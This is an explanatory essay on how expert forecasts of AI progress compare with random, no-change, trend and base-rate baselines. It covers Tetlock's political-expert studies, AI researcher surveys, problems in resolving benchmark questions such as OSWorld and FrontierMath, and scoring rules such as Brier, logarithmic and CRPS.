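# How expert forecasts of AI progress compare with naive and random baselines

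## Why a forecast of AI progress needs a baseline

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or about the effects they will have. People have made such forecasts for about as long as the field has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) traces them back to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s and counts twelve major surveys since 2006. Many respondents to these surveys know a great deal about AI. Finding out whether that knowledge improves their forecasts requires comparing them with a baseline, meaning a rule that produces forecasts with little or no knowledge of the subject.

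### What people forecast, and who does it

Most forecasts concern a benchmark, a milestone or a harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and forecasters predict the best score on a given date. A milestone is a capability that systems either have or lack. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would match or surpass people at translating languages, driving a truck or working as a surgeon. Respondents also forecast harm by estimating the probability that the long-run result of such machines would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.

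A forecaster can answer with a probability ("a 30 per cent chance by 2030"), a date ("2034") or a range ("between 60 and 75 per cent of the tasks"). Dates and ranges need a probability attached before anyone can judge them, because a bare "2034" might mean the year when the event first becomes likely or the year by which the forecaster is nearly sure of it. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability in two ways. In one version, respondents named the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. In the other, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two versions should logically give consistent answers, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. Earlier research gave no clear guidance on which wording produces better forecasts, so the team averaged the two. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put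 the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years for some estimates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked.

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about AI progress. The 352 who answered the 2016 survey had all published the year before at one of two leading conferences in their field. They are one kind of domain expert, meaning someone who works professionally in the field a question is about. For a question about AI and biological weapons, a domain expert may be a biologist who has never trained a model. Surveys also include members of the public, whose answers help show whether professional knowledge improves forecasts.

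Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won it in part by picking out its most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters each year and grouping them in elite teams. These forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky, though working in elite teams may itself have helped. According to AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally dealt with possible geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between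 10 and 90 per cent. Skill at such questions may or may not carry over to forecasts of AI a decade ahead.

### Seventy per cent right

Suppose a commentator says that 70 per cent of her predictions about AI came true. At the start of each month for twenty months, she predicted which of five companies would hold the top score on a certain benchmark at the end of that month, and she was right fourteen times. Someone who picked a company at random each month would expect to be right four times, so by that comparison she looks very good.

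Suppose a forecaster predicts which AI developer will lead in each of twenty months and is right fourteen times, or 70 per cent of the time. If the lead changed hands in only three of those months, someone who knew nothing about AI could have been right seventeen times by always naming the current leader. Fourteen would then be a poor result, and departing from that simple rule would have made her less accurate. If the lead changed in twelve of the months, the same rule would have been right only eight times, and her fourteen correct answers would suggest real insight.

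Her score could also be partly luck. If her questions had all been yes-or-no, tossing a coin would have produced ten right answers on average, and fourteen or more about one time in seventeen. Among a hundred commentators who tossed coins, around six could make the same claim.

Drawing names from a hat and naming the current leader are two of the baselines that matter for AI forecasts:

- The random-answer baseline is the score to expect from someone who answers by chance within the form the question allows.
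- The no-change baseline is the forecast that a quantity stays at its latest value, or that an event does not happen.
- The trend baseline is the forecast that comes from extending past data mechanically, by a rule fixed in advance.
- The base-rate baseline is the same probability for every question, set to how often such events occur.

How hard each baseline is to beat depends on the subject. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat for national borders but easy to beat for a benchmark score that goes up every few months.

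### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known precedent for this kind of test is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. He began collecting their forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, with a new edition in 2017). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* adds that he asked about regions and subjects both inside and outside each person's specialism, and that he had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock's later articles give the total as 28,000 or 29,000. The larger figure is about three times as high, most likely because it counts each probability separately and a typical question had three possible outcomes.

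*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary by Jason Collins, gives an example of such a question. Experts were asked whether a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. Most answers could be checked after one, three or five years. Tetlock then scored each person on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and on discrimination, which is how well the person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

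He compared the experts with several baselines. The results below come from Collins's summary, Tschoegl and Armstrong's review, and a 2011 Cato Unbound essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock.

| Comparison | How it worked | How the average expert did against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (the "chimp") | One third for each of the three outcomes | Slightly better |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Forecasts by people without expertise | Much better |
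| Informed non-experts | Forecasts by well-informed people from outside the field | Barely better, if at all |
| Simple extrapolation | More of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Equations fitted to past data | Much worse |

The experts were also overconfident. In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when they were 90 per cent confident of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time.

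Popular accounts drop most of the table's comparisons and exaggerate the one they keep. The *Journal of Accountancy* told its readers that the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than the dart scores of monkeys. Tetlock objects to this reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, written with Christopher Karvetski and others in 2022 and 2023. He says the study showed that experts struggled to do better than people from other fields, and had trouble beating an extrapolation from base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It did not show that they were no better than dart-tossing chimps. The damaging comparison was with a rule that predicts more of the same, which is harder to dismiss than random guessing. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock explains the result by saying that people expect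 more change in the short term than there is.

The chimp baseline gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, whereas a dart-thrower would pick a single outcome and usually be wrong. Equal chances reflect complete ignorance, but they are perfectly calibrated. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so events rated at one third happen exactly one third of the time. However, the equal-chances rule doesn't discriminate at all between likely and unlikely outcomes. An expert who knows something but overstates it can therefore gain on discrimination, lose on calibration and finish not far ahead of the rule, or even behind it. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the forecasters frequently did worse than equal chances.

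Averages also hide differences in accuracy among the experts. Tetlock called those who explain everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them "foxes". According to Gardner and Tetlock, the hedgehogs did much worse than the equal-chances rule, while the foxes did better than it and sometimes better than extrapolation, though not by much. Tschoegl and Armstrong, however, say that neither group beat simple rules.

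The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2007, complained that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", the ones any expert would get right. He had also divided the possible outcomes into three sensible bands, so a chimp guessing at random benefited from his knowledge and could not predict growth of a million per cent. This is a fair criticism of the random baseline, which is harder to beat when the answer options are already sensible. It is a much weaker defence of the experts against the extrapolation rule, which would also have answered many of the dumb questions correctly.

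Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede another problem, which is that the study was not designed to bring out people's best work. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, and there were no public winners or losers. The study measured what experts say when sent a questionnaire. In that respect it resembles AI surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues, who kept theirs to twelve minutes.

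The study also provided little evidence about long-range forecasts. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman remarking that the average expert in the study would have a hard time outperforming an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and he accepts this as more or less accurate. Yet when he and Karvetski scored old forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the value of expertise varies by topic and that we can't infer how well experts forecast AI from how well they forecast politics.

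### What to expect in the case of AI

Grace and colleagues discuss two reasonable expectations about how well experts forecast AI progress. The pessimistic one starts from Tetlock's finding that political experts were less accurate than crude extrapolation. On this view, AI researchers should do no better, and perhaps worse, because progress in AI relies on scientific breakthroughs, and someone who knows the field thoroughly may have no more idea than an outsider of when the next one will come. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that progress in AI is hard to measure, and judge that most earlier attempts to forecast it were not very effective. They suspect this was partly because many forecasters tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, which has no agreed measure.

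An optimist would expect overall progress in AI to be predictable even if individual breakthroughs are not. Grace and colleagues point to computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, where long-term progress has been very regular, and to similar trends in how well AI systems play games and recognise images. Experts could use these trends to make forecasts. They could also pool their answers, which often gives a much better forecast than picking one person's at random.

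The standard example of a successful AI forecast comes from chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the line correctly pointed to 1997 as the year in which a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov. But one success remembered afterwards does not establish a track record, and this one is weak evidence of expertise because anyone with the same data could have drawn the same line.

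Regular progress makes the future easier to predict for everyone, including someone who only extends the past trend, so experts could forecast accurately without having any advantage. To beat a trend baseline, they would need to know something the past data do not show, such as that a method is about to stop working or that companies are about to spend far more on computing.

No one can yet check how expert forecasts on the largest questions compare with a baseline. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field of forecasting artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, lacks resolved forecasts for testing calibration. Some forecasts on nearer and narrower questions can now be checked. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected 20 of the survey's 32 milestones to arrive within ten years, a period that ended in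 mid-2026.

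## Writing a question whose outcome can be decided

The ten years have passed, but the survey's wording makes some of the 32 milestones impossible to check, so nobody can simply count how many arrived on time. Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide a question's outcome. Writing them involves several choices, and the organisers of AI surveys have had trouble with every one.

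### Define the event

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked each respondent to estimate when AI could "feasibly" do four tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it "in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

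The definition is sensible because the organisers wanted opinions about the technology, and a company may leave a feasible task alone if it is dull or unprofitable. But outsiders can't observe what a laboratory could do within a year. A public demonstration shows that a task was feasible, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the task is too hard or no one has tried it. For example, one task was to defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played, which for a champion is about 50,000. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. A company that has already won at Go has little reason to win again under a handicap, so the lack of such a program is little evidence that the task is infeasible.

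Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in February 2023. He replaced "feasible" with a test he could apply, whether anyone had publicly achieved the task. The definition of "feasible" gives a laboratory a year to achieve the task, so he compared what had been achieved in the six and a half years since the survey with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90 per cent range of seven to fifteen. He thinks his count is probably too low, because laboratories may have done more in private.

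People can disagree about whether a task has been achieved even when the results are public. Another task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) says that DeepMind achieved this with Agent57 in March 2020. Levermore, writing three years later, lists the task as not achieved. A respondent who expected it to take ten years was much too cautious according to Zhang's team, but may still have been right according to Levermore.

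For their late-2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". This made outcomes easier to decide but comparisons with the 2016 survey harder. Nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible, so if the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date than those in 2016, researchers had clearly become more optimistic. If they gave a later date, they might have become more pessimistic or might only have allowed time for someone to do the work. The team also wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to check, but found that it couldn't have all three at once.

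Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept the word "feasible" in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their results are therefore comparable with those from 2016, but anyone who scores them will have the same problem Levermore had.

### Choose the framing

The 2016 survey asked some people for a year and others for a probability, and the two wordings led to very different forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts reports that people asked for a year put a 50 per cent chance 40 years away, while those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30 per cent.

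The gap appeared again in later surveys. In 2019, according to Zhang and colleagues, people asked to name years gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than people asked for probabilities. In 2023, the first group put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The framing also affects forecasts of nearer milestones. Katja Grace (2017), who led the 2016 survey, notes that the median respondent expected either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the framing. The usual figure of 20 comes from averaging the two framings.

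AI Impacts says people consistently give later forecasts when they have to state a probability rather than a year. Levermore disputes "consistently", and the survey's results support him. For 15 of the tasks, respondents who named years put the 50 per cent date exactly ten years away. If the question format made no difference, respondents who stated probabilities would have given a 50 per cent chance within ten years. Their median was lower than that for seven tasks, equal to it for five and higher for three. It was 27.5 per cent for the Top 40 song but 65 per cent for transcribing speech in a noisy place. Because the effect varies so much, a scorer can't remove it by shifting every forecast by the same amount.

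Small changes in the description of an event can matter even more. In each survey, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every *task*. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Yet the 2023 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance within twenty years was 10 per cent for tasks and 0.01 per cent for occupations.

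Grace, Stewart and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differ. People who answered about occupations first had to consider four particular jobs and name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, which may have made them more cautious. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think that a job is more than the tasks that make it up.

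If a question has a deadline, asking for the probability by that date is more practical, because the scorer can use the answer directly. Levermore used the answers that named years, so he had to estimate the probability respondents would have given for five and a half years. When they gave a 10 per cent chance at three years and a 50 per cent chance at ten, he rounded down to 10 per cent, whereas a straight line between the two would have given 24 per cent.

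Deadlines can give too much weight to small errors in timing. A forecaster who gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July gets a bad score if it happens on 14 July. Asking for probabilities at several dates makes such errors matter less.

### State the starting value

A forecaster needs to know the current benchmark score to predict a future one, and anyone who later calculates the no-change baseline needs it too. A survey on AI progress up to the end of 2025, run by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, shows how easily this starting value can be wrong. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, in the middle of that period.

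One question was about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2 per cent when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced a score of about 24 per cent. People who had answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already out of date by the end of 2024. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores, but many people had answered by then.

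Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, reports a final score of 40.7 per cent and an overall median forecast of 40 per cent. That median combines early forecasts that were much too low with later ones that were somewhat too high. A baseline that predicted no change would have been wrong by 39 percentage points before o3 and by 17 after it, so the same forecaster would look much better against the earlier baseline than the later one.

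SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has three possible starting values. The best score was 55 per cent when the survey opened and rose to 62 per cent during December. OpenAI also reported 71.7 per cent for o3, which Epoch AI gives as the score after the announcement. But Binksmith and colleagues say that OpenAI took the best of five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the organisers gave the best score as 35 per cent because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent.

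The survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The organisers gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have said $14.1 billion starting from $4.7 billion, or $19.2 billion starting from $6.4 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the error.

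The word "annualised" may also have confused some forecasters. It usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is much more than the full year's revenue. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure, two clearly used the full year's revenue, and the other 22 didn't make clear which they used.

### Say who measures, and how

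"The best score by 31 December" can only mean the best score that someone has measured. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 means matching an expert's solution. AI Digest asked about the best average over all seven problems, but the result that settled the question, 1.13 from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

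Leaving out two of the seven problems can change the highest possible average score, because the problems' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average is 1.82 over all seven problems, but over five it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out.

The rules also have to tell forecasters how many attempts a system gets, because different limits can be reasonable. For RE-Bench, AI Digest accepted a result that counted the best of Claude's 128 attempts at each problem, because this still cost less than paying a person. For SWE-bench Verified, it accepted only one attempt. Software engineers can't normally check their work against the hidden tests that decide the score, so picking the best of several attempts would have given AI an unfair advantage.

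Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 24 per cent for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was 18.7 per cent. The survey used OpenAI's number as the starting value and Epoch AI's measurements for the result, so the comparison may have missed some real progress.

OSWorld, a set of computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts, caused the most argument. Epoch AI first reported that the best score at the end of 2025 was 66.3 per cent, then changed the figure to 72.6 per cent after writing up the results. The revision mattered because it moved AI from below to just above the human level of 72.4 per cent, the average score of computer science students.

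People had also been betting play money on this question in the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* Its answer options were mostly bands ten percentage points wide, so the revision was enough to change the winning answer. During 2025 the benchmark's makers had introduced a new version, OSWorld-Verified, and stopped adding scores for the old one. One trader argued that the new scores shouldn't count. Eli Lifland, who had helped run the survey, agreed at first, and said he might have to estimate a score for the old version or declare the question void.

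No simple correction would have worked, because scores moved in different directions between the two versions. According to figures collected by a trader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at most 28 per cent on the old version and about 36 per cent on the new one, while an OpenAI system fell from 36 to about 31 per cent. Traders eventually accepted the new scores, and Manifold paid out on the band from 70 to 80 per cent.

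### Say what happens if the yardstick changes

Like OSWorld, other measures have changed while questions about them were open. AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models in four categories. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined those levels and dropped one category, persuasion. This voided the question about persuasion, so forecasts on it could not be scored.

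The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was kept in a different form. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question undecidable too, but Epoch AI's later table of results lists the answer as "yes". Someone evidently decided that the new category was close enough to the old one. That may well be right, but forecasters could not have known in advance that the question would be decided this way.

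Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after finding and addressing errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so correcting the answer can raise a model's score even though the model hasn't improved. A forecast made before the correction may then look too cautious. Other benchmarks have several sets of problems, so a question has to name one. Results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, differ from set to set.

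A question can also become hard to decide if models become too capable for the test it relies on. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Deciding whether a model has reached 40 hours by the end of 2027 therefore also depends on whether METR has built a set of longer tasks by then.

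The simplest protection is to specify the benchmark version in advance. AI Digest did this for Cybench by using the 40 tasks as published in August 2024, regardless of later changes. But this only works if someone keeps running the old version, which nobody did for OSWorld. Keeping the old version also preserves any errors in it. The rules therefore need a fallback, such as a named successor or a named person who will estimate the result, and a date after which the question is void.

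### Choose the answer options

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and others about AI. One question describes three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Forecasters had to predict what percentage of the panel's members would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

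Soon after the institute published the results, Yarrow (2025) argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that even this question's slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The question has no option for less progress. Yarrow thinks this may lead people to treat the slow scenario as the minimum to expect, and would have made the lowest option one in which AI more or less stagnates.

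One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that anyone who expects less progress than the "slow" scenario describes can still choose it, because the question asks only for the best match. The author said that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that forecasters gave the slow scenario only 28 per cent on average, so they didn't seem to find it too ambitious.

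Yarrow answered, correctly, that nobody can tell from one version of a question how another version would have turned out. Surveys of AI researchers show how large such effects can be. Yarrow also cites the institute's own 2023 survey, in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The report's author considers this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities, and says LEAP includes its own tests of framing.

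The missing option makes the question less useful for testing forecasts, whether or not it changed people's answers. Someone who expects no further progress has to give the same answer as someone who expects robots in the kitchen. If the lowest option had been "about the same as today", the question could have distinguished the no-change baseline from forecasts of progress.

Yarrow also objects that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will transform the world by 2030, in which case everyone on the panel would choose "rapid", and a 40 per cent chance that nothing will change, in which case no one would. She could answer 60 per cent, the average share she expects, or 100 per cent, the most likely share. The institute had nevertheless announced that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The author at first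 defended this presentation, but the institute later changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". One of the forecasters admitted misunderstanding the question.

LEAP also includes questions with a clear outcome. In one, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent. In this case the wide disagreement is about the future of AI, and by 2040 it will be clear whose forecasts were closer.

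### Choose which questions to ask

A set of well-written questions can still favour one baseline over another. Suppose an organiser asks a hundred questions about rare events, such as a major accident caused by AI in a particular week, and two of the events happen. Someone who always says "no" is right 98 times. An expert can improve on that only by spotting one or both of the exceptions without raising as many false alarms.

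The no-change baseline also has an advantage on questions about slow-moving quantities. AI Digest's survey included a question about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4 per cent in late 2024 and about 0.6 per cent a year later. The median forecast was 2 per cent, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate.

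Famous benchmarks have the opposite effect, because researchers and companies pay attention to a benchmark while models are still improving on it and drop it when it becomes too easy. SWE-bench Verified is often the first result in Anthropic's announcements of new models, and some people's job is to raise scores on it. On OSWorld, the no-change baseline would have been wrong by 48 percentage points in a year. The trend baseline is much harder to beat on these benchmarks, at least until scores approach their maximum and improvement has to slow.

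An organiser could therefore make the same experts look good or bad by changing the mix of questions. To guard against this, organisers can decide how to choose questions before they know the outcomes, and report results for each type of question separately. They should also be careful with questions that are merely easy to settle. Half of AI Digest's survey was about benchmarks, whose scores are easy to check, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

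### A vague question rewritten

Consider the question "Will AI soon be able to use a computer as well as a person?" Nobody could score the answers, because "soon" has no date and "as well as a person" has no measure. An organiser writing at the start of 2025 could have asked this instead: "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2025, an AI system will complete at least 72.4 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld?" The question would come with these rules:

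| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system reaches 72.4 per cent, the average for computer science students, and someone publishes the result by the deadline. |
| Framing | Forecasters give a probability for a fixed date. |
| Starting value | The best score on 1 January 2025 is 24.5 per cent. |
| Measurement | The benchmark's makers, or an independent tester named in advance, run the system on all 369 tasks. It gets one attempt at each, and a task that fails to run counts as a failure. |
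| Changes to the benchmark | Only the tasks as they stood on 1 January 2025 count. If the makers change them, the organiser pays for a test of the leading system, as it stood at the deadline, on the old tasks. If no one can complete that test by 31 March 2026, the question is void. |
| Answer options | Any probability from 0 to 100 per cent. |

The new question is narrower than the old one. The students typically needed about two minutes for each task, so a "yes" would not mean that AI could do a day's office work. OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so neither 66.3 nor 72.6 per cent could safely have decided the outcome. The organiser would have had to pay for the extra test, which would have made the new question more expensive to settle.

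## Scoring forecasts and working out what a random answer earns

Suppose two people answer the rewritten OSWorld question. One gives yes a probability of 80 per cent, the other 55 per cent, and the answer turns out to be yes. Both leaned the right way, but the more confident one did better. Measuring how much better requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

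### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common rule is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person who said 80 per cent gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the person who said 55 per cent gets 0.2025. If the answer had been no, they would have got 0.64 and 0.3025. A forecaster's final score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and always right, to 1, for one who is always certain and always wrong.

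The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Someone who said 80 per cent gets −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster gave a probability of 1 in 100 and another gave 1 in 10,000. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score, so her average logarithmic score stays infinite however well she forecasts later.

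Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare forecasts of solar flares from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinite, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Trinity's was 0.587. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the logarithmic rule makes a wrong forecast of zero "an unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for surveys, where people may type 0 when they mean "very unlikely". The logarithmic score is still useful for forecasts of rare disasters, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, which are very different opinions.

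Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so scores from the two forecasting websites are not directly comparable (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two reasonable rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. An organiser should therefore name the rule before the outcomes are known.

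### Why honest probabilities earn the best score

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she states what she really believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she states the probability p, she expects a Brier score of

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

She cannot reduce the 0.21, which comes from her own uncertainty about the event. The rest is zero if she says 70 per cent and positive otherwise. Saying 100 per cent raises her expected score to 0.30, and saying 50 per cent raises it to 0.25.

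The gap is squared because the plain gap rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the plain gap as an example of an improper rule. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks an event 70 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and only 0.30 for saying 100 per cent. Anyone who thought an event more likely than not would do best to claim certainty, so the organiser would learn nothing about how confident people were.

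Counting the percentage of correct predictions, as the commentator with 70 per cent did, has a milder fault. Honesty doesn't lower a forecaster's expected score, but forecasts of 51 per cent and 99 per cent score the same, so she has no reason to choose carefully between them.

### Scoring a range

Many questions about AI have numerical answers, such as a benchmark score. The usual scoring rule for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the result be at most 61? At most 62?"), takes the Brier score for each, and adds them up along the whole scale. In symbols, it is the integral over x of (F(x) − o(x))², where F(x) is the stated probability that the result is at most x, and o(x) is 1 if the result is at most x and 0 otherwise.

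Take a forecaster who gives a one-third chance each to benchmark scores of 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The result is 75.

| Part of the scale | Stated chance that the result is at most x | Truth | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.111 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 70 to 75 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.444 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 75 to 80 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.111 | 5 | 0.56 |

Below 60 and above 80 the forecast was certain and correct, which adds nothing. The total is 3.9 percentage points.

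Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that if someone gives a single number with no range, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result. Someone who had said "70" would get 5, slightly worse than the forecaster who spread her probability around 70. If the result had been exactly 70, the single number would have scored 0 and the spread 2.2. A forecast of no change is usually a single number, so this property lets the scorer put that baseline on the same scale as an expert's range.

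A scorer can also calculate the score of a forecaster who knows nothing. If a benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and the result is 75, someone who spreads her probability evenly over the whole scale scores 14.6, while someone who picks a single number at random scores 31.25 on average.

Survey respondents rarely give a whole distribution. They give a median and perhaps a low and a high value, so the scorer needs a fixed rule for filling in the rest. Alternatively, the scorer can use Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, which requires only the two ends of the range and accounts for the range's width and whether it contains the result.

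### What random answers earn

The phrase "no better than chance" has no fixed meaning on a yes-or-no question, because people can answer by chance in several ways.

Always saying 50 per cent leaves a gap of 0.5 whatever happens, so it earns 0.5² = 0.25 every time.

Another way to answer at random is to draw a probability evenly from 0 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, the gap is the number drawn, and its square averages one third, or about 0.333. If the event does happen, the gap is 1 minus the number drawn, which is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its square has the same average.

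A person can also flip a coin to choose between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. The forecast is right half the time, scoring 0, and wrong half the time, scoring 1, so the average score is 0.5.

Finally, she can pick at random among 10, 50 and 90 per cent. If the event happens, these forecasts score 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.357. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed and the average is the same.

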